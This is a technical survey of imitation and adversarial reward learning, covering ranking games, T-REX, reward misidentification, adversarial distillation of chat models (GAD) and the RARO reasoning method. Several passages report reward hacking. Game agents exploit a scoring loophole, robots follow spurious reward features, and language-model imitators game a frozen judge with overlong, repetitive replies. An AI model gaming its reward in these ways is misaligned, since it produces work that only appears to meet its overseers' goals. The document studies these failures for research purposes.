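- **Reward as leader.** The imitator trains more fully, while the reward changes slowly because it also has to rank the expert above all earlier versions of the imitator. In the example, A earns more while its share of the pooled behavior is below 80 percent, and B earns more once it is above.

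The version with the policy as leader adapted faster when the expert changed its goal during training, while the version with the reward as leader adapted faster when the robot's body became 20 percent heavier.

### How close the ranking game stays to the expert

Sikchi and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the expert's return J_E and the imitator's return J, both measured by the expert's unknown reward:

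|J_E − J| ≤ (4M/(1 − γ)) · √(((1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√ε_r)/k).

M is the maximum per-step value of the expert's reward, and R_max is the maximum for the learned reward. The error ε_π measures how far the imitator is from the best policy under the learned reward, and ε_r measures how badly the learned reward generalizes from a finite sample. If both errors are zero, the two returns are equal.

The bound limits the difference in both directions, so it also restricts how far the imitator can outperform the expert. It is too loose to predict results. If M, R_max and k are 1, γ is 0.99 and ε_π is zero, an ε_r of one in a million allows a difference of 25, when the largest possible return is 100. A larger k tightens the bound, but intermediate values worked better in practice because the scale of the reward affects reinforcement learning.

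In the experiments, each method received one expert trajectory without its actions. The main version of the ranking game generated extra rankings by blending the imitator's trajectories with the expert's and assigning them targets between 0 and k. Scores are percentages of the expert's performance.

| Body | GAIL without actions | Policy as leader | Reward as leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 81 | 87 | 99 |
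| Half-cheetah | 14 | 94 | 101 |
| Walker | 84 | 94 | 93 |
| Ant | 20 | 99 | 93 |
| Humanoid | 4 | 97 | 94 |

The ranking game came close to the expert on every body tested but didn't noticeably surpass it. Another method without extra rankings, f-IRL, scored between 71 and 101, so comparing the ranking game only with GAIL exaggerates its advantage. Further tests linked the gains in learning speed mainly to the new loss, control over the reward's range, and how often each player updates.

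Extra rankings mattered more on two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand. Methods that had only the expert's observations failed at both. The ranking game solved them after receiving 10 more trajectories ranked by the true reward. T-REX, which also had rankings that included the expert, did not reach the expert's level. This suggests that rankings can help an imitator reach the expert's behavior even when the goal is to match the expert.

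### Past the demonstrator

Whether an imitator stops at the demonstrator's level depends largely on whether the reward changes as it learns. An updated discriminator stops scoring an option higher once the imitator chooses it often enough, while a fixed reward keeps scoring it higher. Even a discriminator's score would lead the imitator past the demonstrator if it stayed fixed during training, as the example with options A and B shows.

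| Method | Rankings | Where ideal training leads |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Expert above current imitator | The demonstrator's behavior |
| T-REX | Fixed, by quality | Whatever earns the most learned reward |
| D-REX | Fixed, by amount of noise | Whatever earns the most learned reward |
| Ranking game, one ranking | Expert above imitator, updated | The demonstrator's behavior |
| Ranking game, extra rankings | Both kinds | Near the demonstrator, though extra rankings can weaken the guarantee |

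An agent that outperforms its demonstrator imitates it less faithfully. When T-REX was trained on the worst half-cheetah demonstrations, in which the robot crawled, its agent crawled in a similar style but covered almost four times the distance. A discriminator with access to the robot's speed could easily have distinguished the agent from the demonstrator.

On Q*bert, both imitators learned behavior that was not in the demonstrations. T-REX's imitator found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, and D-REX's exploited a loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Neither paper measured how similar the imitators were to their demonstrators, because the goal was a higher score. A program that scores 6,869 after learning from novices who scored at most 875 is a poor model of a novice because it plays so much better.

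Brown and colleagues give a condition under which improvement is guaranteed. Let J* be the best possible return and J_D the demonstrator's average return. The imitator beats the demonstrator if

J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and ε_Φ measures how much the imitator's behavior differs from the best possible behavior. If γ is 0.99, an error of only 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side. The condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor, and it can't be met when the demonstrator is optimal. It also requires the learned reward to be accurate everywhere, including in situations absent from the demonstrations.

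### Rewards that follow the wrong feature

A reward can rank recorded behavior correctly and still fail this requirement. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this on simulated robots. They added different amounts of noise to a trained program, as D-REX does to its clone, but ranked the resulting trajectories by the true reward. They then trained a reward on 52,326 comparisons and trained an imitator on that reward.

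| Task | Comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The accuracy figures are for comparisons the reward network had not trained on. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing behavior a higher total than the successful one, so weak reinforcement learning wasn't the cause. The reaching arm folded up and spun rapidly because speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data. In the feeding task, most recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

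The half-cheetah was an exception, at least with more data, which agreed with T-REX's results. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple: it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. T-REX's success on the half-cheetah is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where good behavior depends on several things at once.

Tien and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked. They first trained a discriminator to recognize behavior unlike the training data and used it to penalize the imitator for straying. They did not update this discriminator while the imitator learned, and the imitator exploited it too, with even worse results. They also repeatedly compared the imitator's latest behavior with older recordings and retrained the reward. After 50 rounds, the reward still classified comparisons well, but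 the imitator still performed poorly.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking for a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Its method, ReCouPLe, splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part aligned with the stated reason and a remainder. The network is trained so that the first part explains the preference and, in one version, the remainder contributes the same score to both trajectories.

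The researchers tested ReCouPLe on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same color within each task, and the test swapped the colors. On the picking task, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward ranked 54 percent of test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing, while ReCouPLe reached 82 percent. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it still reached 78 percent. The researchers generated the preferences and reasons automatically, and people may give vaguer or wrong reasons.

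Kim and colleagues replace the rankings with an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best return. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound. They constructed cases in which it recovers suitable rewards almost exactly while a ranking-based estimator keeps a constant error. The bounds also work for demonstrators who are equally good at different tasks, where a strict ranking provides no information. But the method requires knowing roughly how good each demonstrator is.

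### Adding comparisons to absolute labels

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with absolute labels to train a reward model for robotics on more than a million recordings of robots and people. In a successful attempt, the absolute label for each video frame is the fraction of the task completed so far, estimated from elapsed time. Failed attempts have no obvious progress label, because progress can go up and down, but they are easy to rank below successes. The model therefore also learns to choose the better of two videos.

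Liang and colleagues removed these components one at a time and measured how well the model ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. With progress labels alone, τ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, even without recordings of failures, and adding those recordings raised it to 0.64. When the full model provided the reward for a real robot arm, success on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for the strongest competing reward model.

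This is better evidence for comparison than T-REX's results against GAIL, because the first step changes the training objective but not the data. However, it concerns judgments of task success, not of whether behavior looks human.

Good rankings don't guarantee a good reward for each step, either. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a model trained on progress and preferences was highly accurate at telling successful attempts from failed ones. But robots trained on its step-by-step rewards averaged 19.4 percent for area under the evaluation curve, compared with 36.7 percent when training used relations between levels of progress instead of preferences. The pairwise judgments also depended on presentation order, with an accuracy of 92.6 percent when the successful attempt came first and 99.3 percent when it came second.

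## Copying a language model from its text: generative adversarial distillation

The rankings in T-REX and its successors record which behavior is better, while comparative discriminators for text again judge which sample is the demonstration. *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced RankGAN, whose discriminator ranks a machine-written sentence against human-written ones by how closely each resembles a human-written reference. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) used a network that takes two sentences and classifies the first as better, worse or indistinguishable. It rewarded the imitator for improving on its own earlier sentences, because at first the imitator almost never fooled a discriminator that compared its sentences with human ones. Progress on text GANs later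 stalled because rewards were rare, the imitators lost variety, and supervised copying was harder to beat than the early papers had suggested.

Zhou and colleagues got better results with comparison in their own tests. They measured the perplexity of image captions, which is lower when an existing language model assigns the captions higher probability. Supervised copying scored 338, and adversarial training without the comparative discriminator scored 342. Comparing the imitator's captions with human ones lowered this to 277, and comparing them with its own earlier captions lowered it to 231. RankGAN, which they reran, scored 391. The version without comparison also calculated its rewards differently, so comparison may not explain the whole difference.

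Perplexity also ignores variety, so a model that keeps repeating one good sentence scores well. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters by changing the temperature, a setting that makes a language model's output more predictable when lowered. On a standard synthetic test of quality, where lower is better, RankGAN had scored 8.25 and supervised copying 9.40. Lowering the supervised model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50 without further training. When the paper compared models at equal variety, supervised copying matched or beat every GAN it tested. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap, but the supervised model's sentences were still more varied on one measure.

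### How GAD works

Zhou and colleagues used a small, single-layer network as the imitator. In November 2025, Chi and colleagues at Microsoft started instead from chat models with billions of parameters, which already wrote fluently. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), is a form of distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one. Companies often give outsiders a model's text but not the probabilities behind each word, so GAD uses only the text.

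The demonstrator was GPT-5-Chat, a closed model from OpenAI. Chi and colleagues collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The imitators were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

1. During a warm-up, the imitator goes through the data once by supervised copying. The discriminator starts as a copy of the imitator with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. It learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the imitator's.
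2. The imitator then writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. The discriminator scores each answer, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards to update the imitator.
4. The discriminator's training pairs each of the eight answers with GPT-5-Chat's answer to the same prompt. An update lowers the average Bradley-Terry loss over the eight pairs.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data.

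GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns the scores r₁, …, r₈ into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A small penalty keeps the imitator close to a fixed reference model.

Suppose a group had only four answers, with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The unknown prompt offset cancels, but GRPO also divides by the spread, so scores of 2.01, 2, 2 and 1.99 give the same advantages. As the imitator approaches the demonstrator, the real differences between its answers shrink, and GRPO magnifies the remaining noise in the discriminator's scores.

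GRPO compares the imitator's answers only with each other, as it would with an absolute discriminator, so only step 4 compares them with GPT-5-Chat's.

### Better answers, but not always closer copies

Chi and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, as the judge. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated both that answer and the imitator's from 1 to 10. The score is the imitator's percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. In each cell below, the first number is the score on unused prompts from the same source as the training data, and the second is the average over three other collections of prompts.

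| Imitator | Before training | Supervised copying | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

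GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 and 49.8. GAD did best in every row, and its advantage over supervised copying was usually larger on the unfamiliar prompts. In almost every matchup, human annotators preferred GAD's answers in more than half of the comparisons and the competing answers in fewer than 30 percent.

These scores measure how good the answers are, not how closely they resemble GPT-5-Chat's. The largest imitator scored higher than GPT-5-Chat, while a perfect copy would have matched it. On the familiar prompts, that imitator's answers averaged 439 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 319 for supervised copying. Supervised copying also reproduced more of GPT-5-Chat's short word sequences. Chi and colleagues attribute this to memorized wording and argue that GAD captures the overall style better. They may be right about style, but a discriminator could use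 length alone to distinguish GAD's answers from GPT-5-Chat's more often than chance.

### What the pairwise loss adds

Chi and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the Bradley-Terry loss using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is the most direct test of pairwise comparison. In a separate test, they kept the Bradley-Terry loss but used a larger discriminator.

| Training method | Familiar source | Other prompts |
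|---|---|---|
| Supervised copying | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD, cross-entropy | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD, Bradley-Terry | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| GAD, Bradley-Terry, discriminator with 7 billion parameters | 47.8 | 46.9 |

GAD was barely better than supervised copying when it used a cross-entropy loss. The pairwise loss accounts for 1.0 of the 1.4 points gained on familiar prompts and 1.5 of the 1.7 gained on unfamiliar ones. Chi and colleagues say the pairwise loss makes the discriminator's training more stable.

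In theory, both losses lead to the same ranking of answers to a prompt, so the benefit must come from how a real discriminator learns from limited data. One possible reason is that both answers in a pair share a prompt, so anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels. An absolute discriminator has to learn where the boundary lies for each kind of prompt.

The evidence is thin. The test covers one model size and relies on one AI judge, GPT-4o, and Chi and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, among those with answers of acceptable length, so the judge's scores influenced which checkpoints were compared. Other choices mattered about as much as the loss. Using the larger discriminator lowered scores by 1.1 and 1.0 points, and skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter imitator's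 scores by 1.8 and 2.3. A different balance between imitator and discriminator might have suited cross-entropy better.

Later work by other groups supports GAD's advantage over supervised copying, though not in every case. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, with GPT-5 as the demonstrator and a different judge. GAD beat supervised copying on all four test sets for three imitators, but did worse on two of the four for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

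The gains were small in mathematics. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that GAD raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 24.2 to 27.5 percent. The discriminator learns what GPT-5-Chat's solutions look like, and a wrong solution can look much the same. Their own method reached 65.0 percent, but it has the demonstrator write criteria for each problem and check the imitator's answers against them, which provides far more information than stored answers do.

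### When all eight answers score alike

Cui and colleagues also identified a conflict between the discriminator's loss and GRPO. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so for a given average score, it is lowest when all eight answers score the same, but GRPO can learn only from differences between their scores. In one GAD run, about 8.5 percent of groups had a spread less than 15 percent as large as the overall spread of scores, and this share hardly changed during training.

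This is consistent with the optimal-score theorem, under which answers with different density ratios get different scores, because the theorem covers every answer that either model could give. If GPT-5-Chat sometimes gave one of the imitator's eight answers, minimizing the loss would give that answer a higher score. With one stored answer per prompt and an enormous number of possible texts, such matches are extremely rare, so the discriminator has to use other prompts to learn most of the differences between answers.

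The same conflict arises with an absolute discriminator. Its cross-entropy loss on an imitator's answer with score s is log(1 + e^s), which is also convex, so the discriminator likewise tends to flatten its scores.

Cui and colleagues added a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls each group of scores toward the spread of a bell curve. They also enlarged the bigger differences between scores before calculating the advantages. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, these changes raised the judge's score on familiar prompts from 48.4 to 50.2. But the extra term encourages a spread even if all eight answers match the demonstrator equally well, so it could push a perfect imitator away from a match. The higher judge's score doesn't show that the answers became closer copies of the demonstrator's.

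### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

A discriminator learns to score answers from the imitator that produced its training data. To test what happens when the imitator changes but the discriminator doesn't, Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on answers from an imitator that had finished its warm-up. They then froze the discriminator and used its scores as rewards. After about 300 steps, the imitator was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times GPT-5-Chat's average length. When the discriminator instead kept learning alongside the imitator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

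The frozen discriminator had probably learned to associate some feature of longer answers with GPT-5-Chat. Its training data contained few or no extremely long answers from the imitator, so it had not been trained to score them low. A co-trained discriminator receives these answers as negative examples as soon as the imitator starts to produce them.

The same problem appeared in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), where a fixed AI judge rewarded an imitator for realistic replies. The imitator learned to write very long replies, repeat recent turns word for word and offer several possible replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these behaviors but led to others.

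*DIAL* (2025), a method for simulating the user's side of a conversation, updates its discriminator between rounds of training. In each round, the discriminator ranks several versions of the least convincing messages, and the imitator then learns from this fixed set of preferences. This limits how far the imitator can exploit any one version of the discriminator.

Chi and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss for both the frozen and the co-trained discriminator, so their result is evidence for updating the discriminator but not for pairwise comparison. Co-training may not fully remove the drift toward longer answers, since GAD's answers to familiar prompts were still longer than GPT-5-Chat's.

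### Which behaviors a limited imitator keeps

In Chi and colleagues' toy test, GAD concentrated on the modes it could reach, while supervised copying spread over all ten outputs. A made-up case shows why. The demonstrator chooses outputs 1 and 8 in 45 percent of cases each and divides the rest equally among the other eight. Suppose the imitator can either choose all ten outputs equally often, or choose output 1 in 91 percent of cases and each of the others in 1 percent, with no other settings available.

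| Imitator | KL(p‖q), the measure for supervised copying | KL(q‖p), the measure for a log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs equally often | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Mostly output 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 |

Lower values are better. The even spread scores better under supervised copying, because the focused imitator almost never produces output 8. The focused imitator scores better under the log-ratio reward, because most of its outputs are common in the demonstrations, whereas 80 percent of the even spread's outputs are ones the demonstrator rarely chooses.

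This tradeoff can be good for a chatbot, since a user who asks one question sees one answer and may not care which of several good styles it has. But it makes imitation less faithful. If half of people would answer a question one way and half another, an imitator that always gives the first answer looks human in any single reply but misrepresents people as a group. Average ratings of individual answers, like those from GPT-4o, don't show this problem.

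### Keeping earlier answers as negatives

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta proposed keeping some of the imitator's earlier answers, called persistent negatives, in the discriminator's training data, because the imitator's answers change as the two models train together. Without these earlier answers, a kind of mistake missing from the latest batch would also be missing from the discriminator's training data, even if the imitator could easily make it again. They keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, each containing a prompt, the imitator's answer and GPT-5-Chat's answer, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. GRPO still updates the imitator only on new answers.

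Zhou and colleagues had already kept earlier sentences for their imitator to beat, and Cai and colleagues use a replay buffer in their work on reasoning.

In Ma and colleagues' two-option example, the ideal gap is log 16, or 2.77, when the demonstrator chooses A 80 percent of the time and the imitator only 20 percent. Suppose that recent versions of the imitator chose A half the time. If half of the negatives come from them, A makes up 35 percent of all negatives, and the gap becomes

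log((0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65)) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01.

A still scores higher, but the score reacts less to the latest change in the imitator. But in this example, the smaller gap would not affect the imitator, because with only two possible scores in a group, dividing by the spread gives the same advantages for any positive gap. Ma and colleagues note that with more kinds of answer, the pool changes some gaps more than others, which can change the advantages.

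The pool also introduces a bias. If the imitator has just reached 80 percent A while the pool still contains 50 percent A, the ideal gap is 0.77 instead of zero, and training continues to favor A. In Ma and colleagues' theory, persistent negatives make the reward more accurate only if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. Their pool covers about 16 updates, which limits how outdated it can become.

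They trained two imitators with three random seeds each and used three AI judges. The scores below are averages over four test sets.

| Imitator and judge | Supervised copying | GAD | GAD with persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
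| Llama 3.1 8B, judge Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives improved the averages by 1.0 to 2.0 points with the same amount of discriminator training. They also helped in all 24 combinations of imitator, judge and test set, although these aren't independent tests. The gain is about as large as the one Chi and colleagues got from the pairwise loss. In the table, GAD's advantage over supervised copying also depends on the judge, ranging from 0.1 to 1.9 points for the Qwen imitator.

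Before each update, Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the imitator's new one. Over 748 updates, the discriminator in ordinary GAD fell below 50 percent six times, and the one in GAD with persistent negatives did so once. A discriminator below 50 percent is worse than guessing and may reward the wrong answers. This is only one run, and each discriminator faced a different imitator.

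The imitators' answers had improved by the judges' standards, but they were usually still easy to tell from GPT-5-Chat's. In the same measurements, averaged over training, the discriminator identified GPT-5-Chat's answer in 89 percent of pairs with ordinary GAD and 90 percent with persistent negatives.

### Can Bradley-Terry training distort probabilities?

Faithful imitation also requires producing each outcome in the right proportion. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that pairwise training can make accurate proportions much worse. Their model assigned a probability to each of twelve possible outcomes when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. They ran 80 variations of each push to measure the true frequencies, and the model's probabilities were close to these before pairwise training.

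They then continued training with comparisons. The simulator produced an actual outcome, and a judge chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The Bradley-Terry loss raised the model's probability for the winner relative to the loser. After training, the model put 33% to 43% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 variations. Training on the same comparisons with a different loss, which took the judge's rule into account, kept this share at or below 1.4%.

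An example with three outcomes on a line shows the cause. Suppose the cube ends up on the left in half of the trials, on the right in the other half, and never in the middle. When it lands on the right, the middle is closer than the left, so the middle beats the left in half of their comparisons. By symmetry, the middle also beats the right half the time, and left and right are equally matched. The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore lowest when all three outcomes have the same probability, so the middle gets one third even though the cube never lands there. More comparisons don't help, because this is the optimum of the loss.

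An ideal co-trained discriminator avoids this error because its labels record where a sample came from, not which sample is closer to a demonstration. The middle outcome would never appear in the demonstrations, so it would lose every comparison with them and its score would keep falling. Once the imitator chose left and right equally often and never the middle, left and right would have the same score, so the reward would no longer favor either.

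The problem could return if an AI judge chose the answer more similar to the demonstration and its choices replaced the labels. It could also return if someone treated the discriminator's scores as probabilities. In Ma and colleagues' example, converting the gap of log 16 into a probability gives 94 percent for A, although the demonstrator chooses A only 80 percent of the time. The scores describe how the demonstrator and imitator differ, so they give the demonstrator's proportions only when combined with the imitator's.

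In-between answers resemble two common kinds of demonstration, so a real discriminator might also reward them until the imitator produces enough of them to serve as negative examples. Shi and colleagues used a fixed judge and trained the predicting model directly on its choices, so their experiment doesn't show how large this effect would be in GAD.

### From copying a model to copying people

In all of these GAD experiments, the demonstrator was another language model. It generates text as the imitator does, one token at a time from the prompt, so a sufficiently capable imitator could in principle come close to matching it. Human answers depend on things that aren't in the prompt, such as who is writing, what they know and how much time they have. A collection of human answers also mixes many writers, often with only one answer per prompt. Orsini and colleagues found that the best settings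 in control tasks changed when the demonstrators were people instead of trained programs, so GAD's advantage may not carry over to human text.

The measure of success would also have to change. GPT-4o rated answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a model that imitated people faithfully would lose points for the short, vague or mistaken answers people sometimes give.

The closest evidence on human writing comes from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), in which Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a language model to fix bugs in programs, using 22,000 fixes by human programmers. The reward was zero if the program failed its tests. Otherwise, it was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written the fix. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent, and the edits were close in size to the human fixes. A model trained only to pass the tests tended to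 rewrite the whole program, while one trained only with the discriminator made small edits but didn't become more accurate.

They also trained a model on human-written stories, using an AI judge's preferences instead of the program tests. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 percent, and its stories were more varied and closer to human style than those of a model trained on the judge's preferences alone. The discriminator received short descriptions of the stories because, with the full text, it could have relied on superficial differences such as wordiness or formatting.

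Damani and colleagues trained an absolute discriminator with cross-entropy on one sample at a time. They showed that a language model can learn some features of human writing from a co-trained discriminator, but they did not compare it with a pairwise version.

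## Learning to reason from expert answers: the relativistic critic of RARO

The discriminators in GAD and in the work of Damani and colleagues score one answer at a time, whereas Cai and colleagues show theirs an expert's answer and the imitator's answer together. Cai and colleagues designed their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), to train a language model to reason on tasks where no program can check the result. Reasoning here means writing out intermediate steps before answering.

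The training data contains questions and experts' final answers, but not the reasoning behind them. This is a problem for supervised copying. To make an expert's answer a to a question q more probable, training would have to add up its probability over every chain of reasoning z that the model could write first:

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(a, z|q).

There are far too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over, so in practice supervised copying trains the model to answer without reasoning first. RARO lets the imitator write its own reasoning and rewards only the answer that follows.

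### One model in two roles

A single language model serves as both the imitator and the discriminator, which the paper calls a critic. Training repeats four steps.

1. The imitator makes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt contains reasoning and a final answer.
2. For each attempt, the discriminator receives the question and two final answers, the expert's and the imitator's, with nothing to show which is which. It reasons in text, then picks one answer or declares a tie. This verdict determines the imitator's reward.
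3. The discriminator also practices on pairs of its own. Half come from the current batch and half from a store of all earlier answers.
4. GRPO updates the shared model to increase both the imitator's and the discriminator's rewards.

Write v for the verdict and 1(…) for a quantity that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rewards are

R_discriminator = 1(v = expert) + τ_D · 1(v = tie)

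R_imitator = 1(v = imitator) + τ_I · 1(v = tie).

For mathematics, τ_D is 0.55 and τ_I is 0.6. A discriminator that is 80 percent sure which answer is the expert's gets an average reward of 0.8 for choosing that answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. Declaring a tie gives the higher average reward whenever its confidence is below 55 percent. For poems, τ_D is 0.5, so a tie never gives a higher average reward than choosing the answer it thinks more likely to be the expert's.

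Ties also create a risk that training will collapse. A clear verdict gives the two roles a total reward of 1, while a tie gives them 1.15. If the discriminator always declares a tie, it receives slightly more than it would by guessing, and the imitator receives 0.6 whatever it writes, so the imitator has nothing to learn from. Training collapsed in this way in two of the paper's experiments.

### Why Cai and colleagues gave up the absolute version

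Cai and colleagues first derived an absolute discriminator from inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an imitator maximizes a reward r(a, q) minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model π_ref. Its best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(a, q)/β). Choosing r to make the experts' answers as probable as possible under this policy gives an update that raises r for experts' answers and lowers it for the imitator's. If r is the probability that the discriminator labels an answer "expert", the update amounts to giving the discriminator a reward of 1 for each correct label. The imitator receives a reward of 1 whenever the discriminator labels its answer "expert".

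They gave two reasons for abandoning this version. First, as the imitator improves, its answers become harder to classify without another answer for comparison. Second, once the imitator's answers match the experts', the discriminator does no better than chance, which makes the imitator's updates noisy.

The noise arises because the reward is a sampled verdict. Suppose all 16 attempts are as good as the expert's answer. A discriminator that guesses gives about half of them 1 and the rest 0, and GRPO then reinforces the ones that happened to get 1. A discriminator trained with cross-entropy, as in GAIL, would instead output a probability of one half for every attempt. Using that probability as the reward would give GRPO no differences to reinforce.

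The tie option solves this problem. Pairing alone doesn't, because a discriminator comparing two equally good answers also has to guess. Since the discriminator's reward is 0.55 for a tie and 0.5 on average for a guess, it learns to declare ties, and all 16 attempts receive a reward of 0.6. An absolute discriminator could have a similar option to answer "unsure".

### Joint reading and a difference of scores

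RARO's discriminator reads both answers together, so it can use one to judge the other, for example by detecting that they are identical. GAD's discriminator cannot do this because it scores each answer separately.

Seeing both answers together doesn't help an ideal discriminator, because the best possible pairwise judgment is a difference between two scores, each computed from one answer alone. But an ideal discriminator has the probability of every answer under the demonstrations for each question. A real one lacks these probabilities for a new question, and the expert's answer is a sample from the missing distribution. In mathematics, where all experts should give the same answer, one sample is enough to identify the whole distribution, whereas one poem gives very little information about the other poems that experts might have written.

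Even in mathematics, the discriminator has to identify the expert's answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, some of the imitator's attempts give 15, and the discriminator's reasoning favors 12 in 70 percent of cases.

| Imitator's answer | Average reward, absolute verdict | Average reward, RARO |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The absolute verdict gives a correct answer a reward of 1 in 70 percent of cases and 0 in the rest. When the answer is correct, RARO's discriminator sees two identical answers and can declare a tie every time, for a reward of 0.6. The main benefit of reading the answers together in this example is therefore a steadier reward for correct answers. It helps with wrong answers only if seeing both numbers makes the problem easier, as it often does in a multiple-choice test.

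### Results against supervised copying and a true verifier

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models that had no special training in reasoning. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The third task is writing poems, with about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and later judged whether the expert's poem or the imitator's was better.

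The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and the win rate against expert poems for the third. The true verifier is a program that checks the imitator's answer during training.

| Task and model size | Before training | Supervised copying | Best method without a verifier, except RARO | RARO | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
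| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems, 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poems, 3 billion | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | – |
| Poems, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

On DeepMath, the strongest alternative rewarded reasoning that made the model more likely to produce the expert's answer. The same method reached only 2.2 percent on Countdown.

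On Countdown, RARO achieved 94 percent of the improvement that the true verifier produced. On DeepMath, it achieved 55 to 61 percent, depending on the model's size. Checking a Countdown expression takes only a few steps, but checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. This suggests that RARO's main limit is how well the discriminator can check answers.

The imitator trained with RARO also learned to solve Countdown problems by trying combinations and rejecting those that came out too high or too low. In one published example, it reached 24 on its twentieth attempt. Its accuracy rose from 33.1 percent with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3 percent with 4,096, while the supervised model, which had learned to answer directly, stayed at 40.7 percent.

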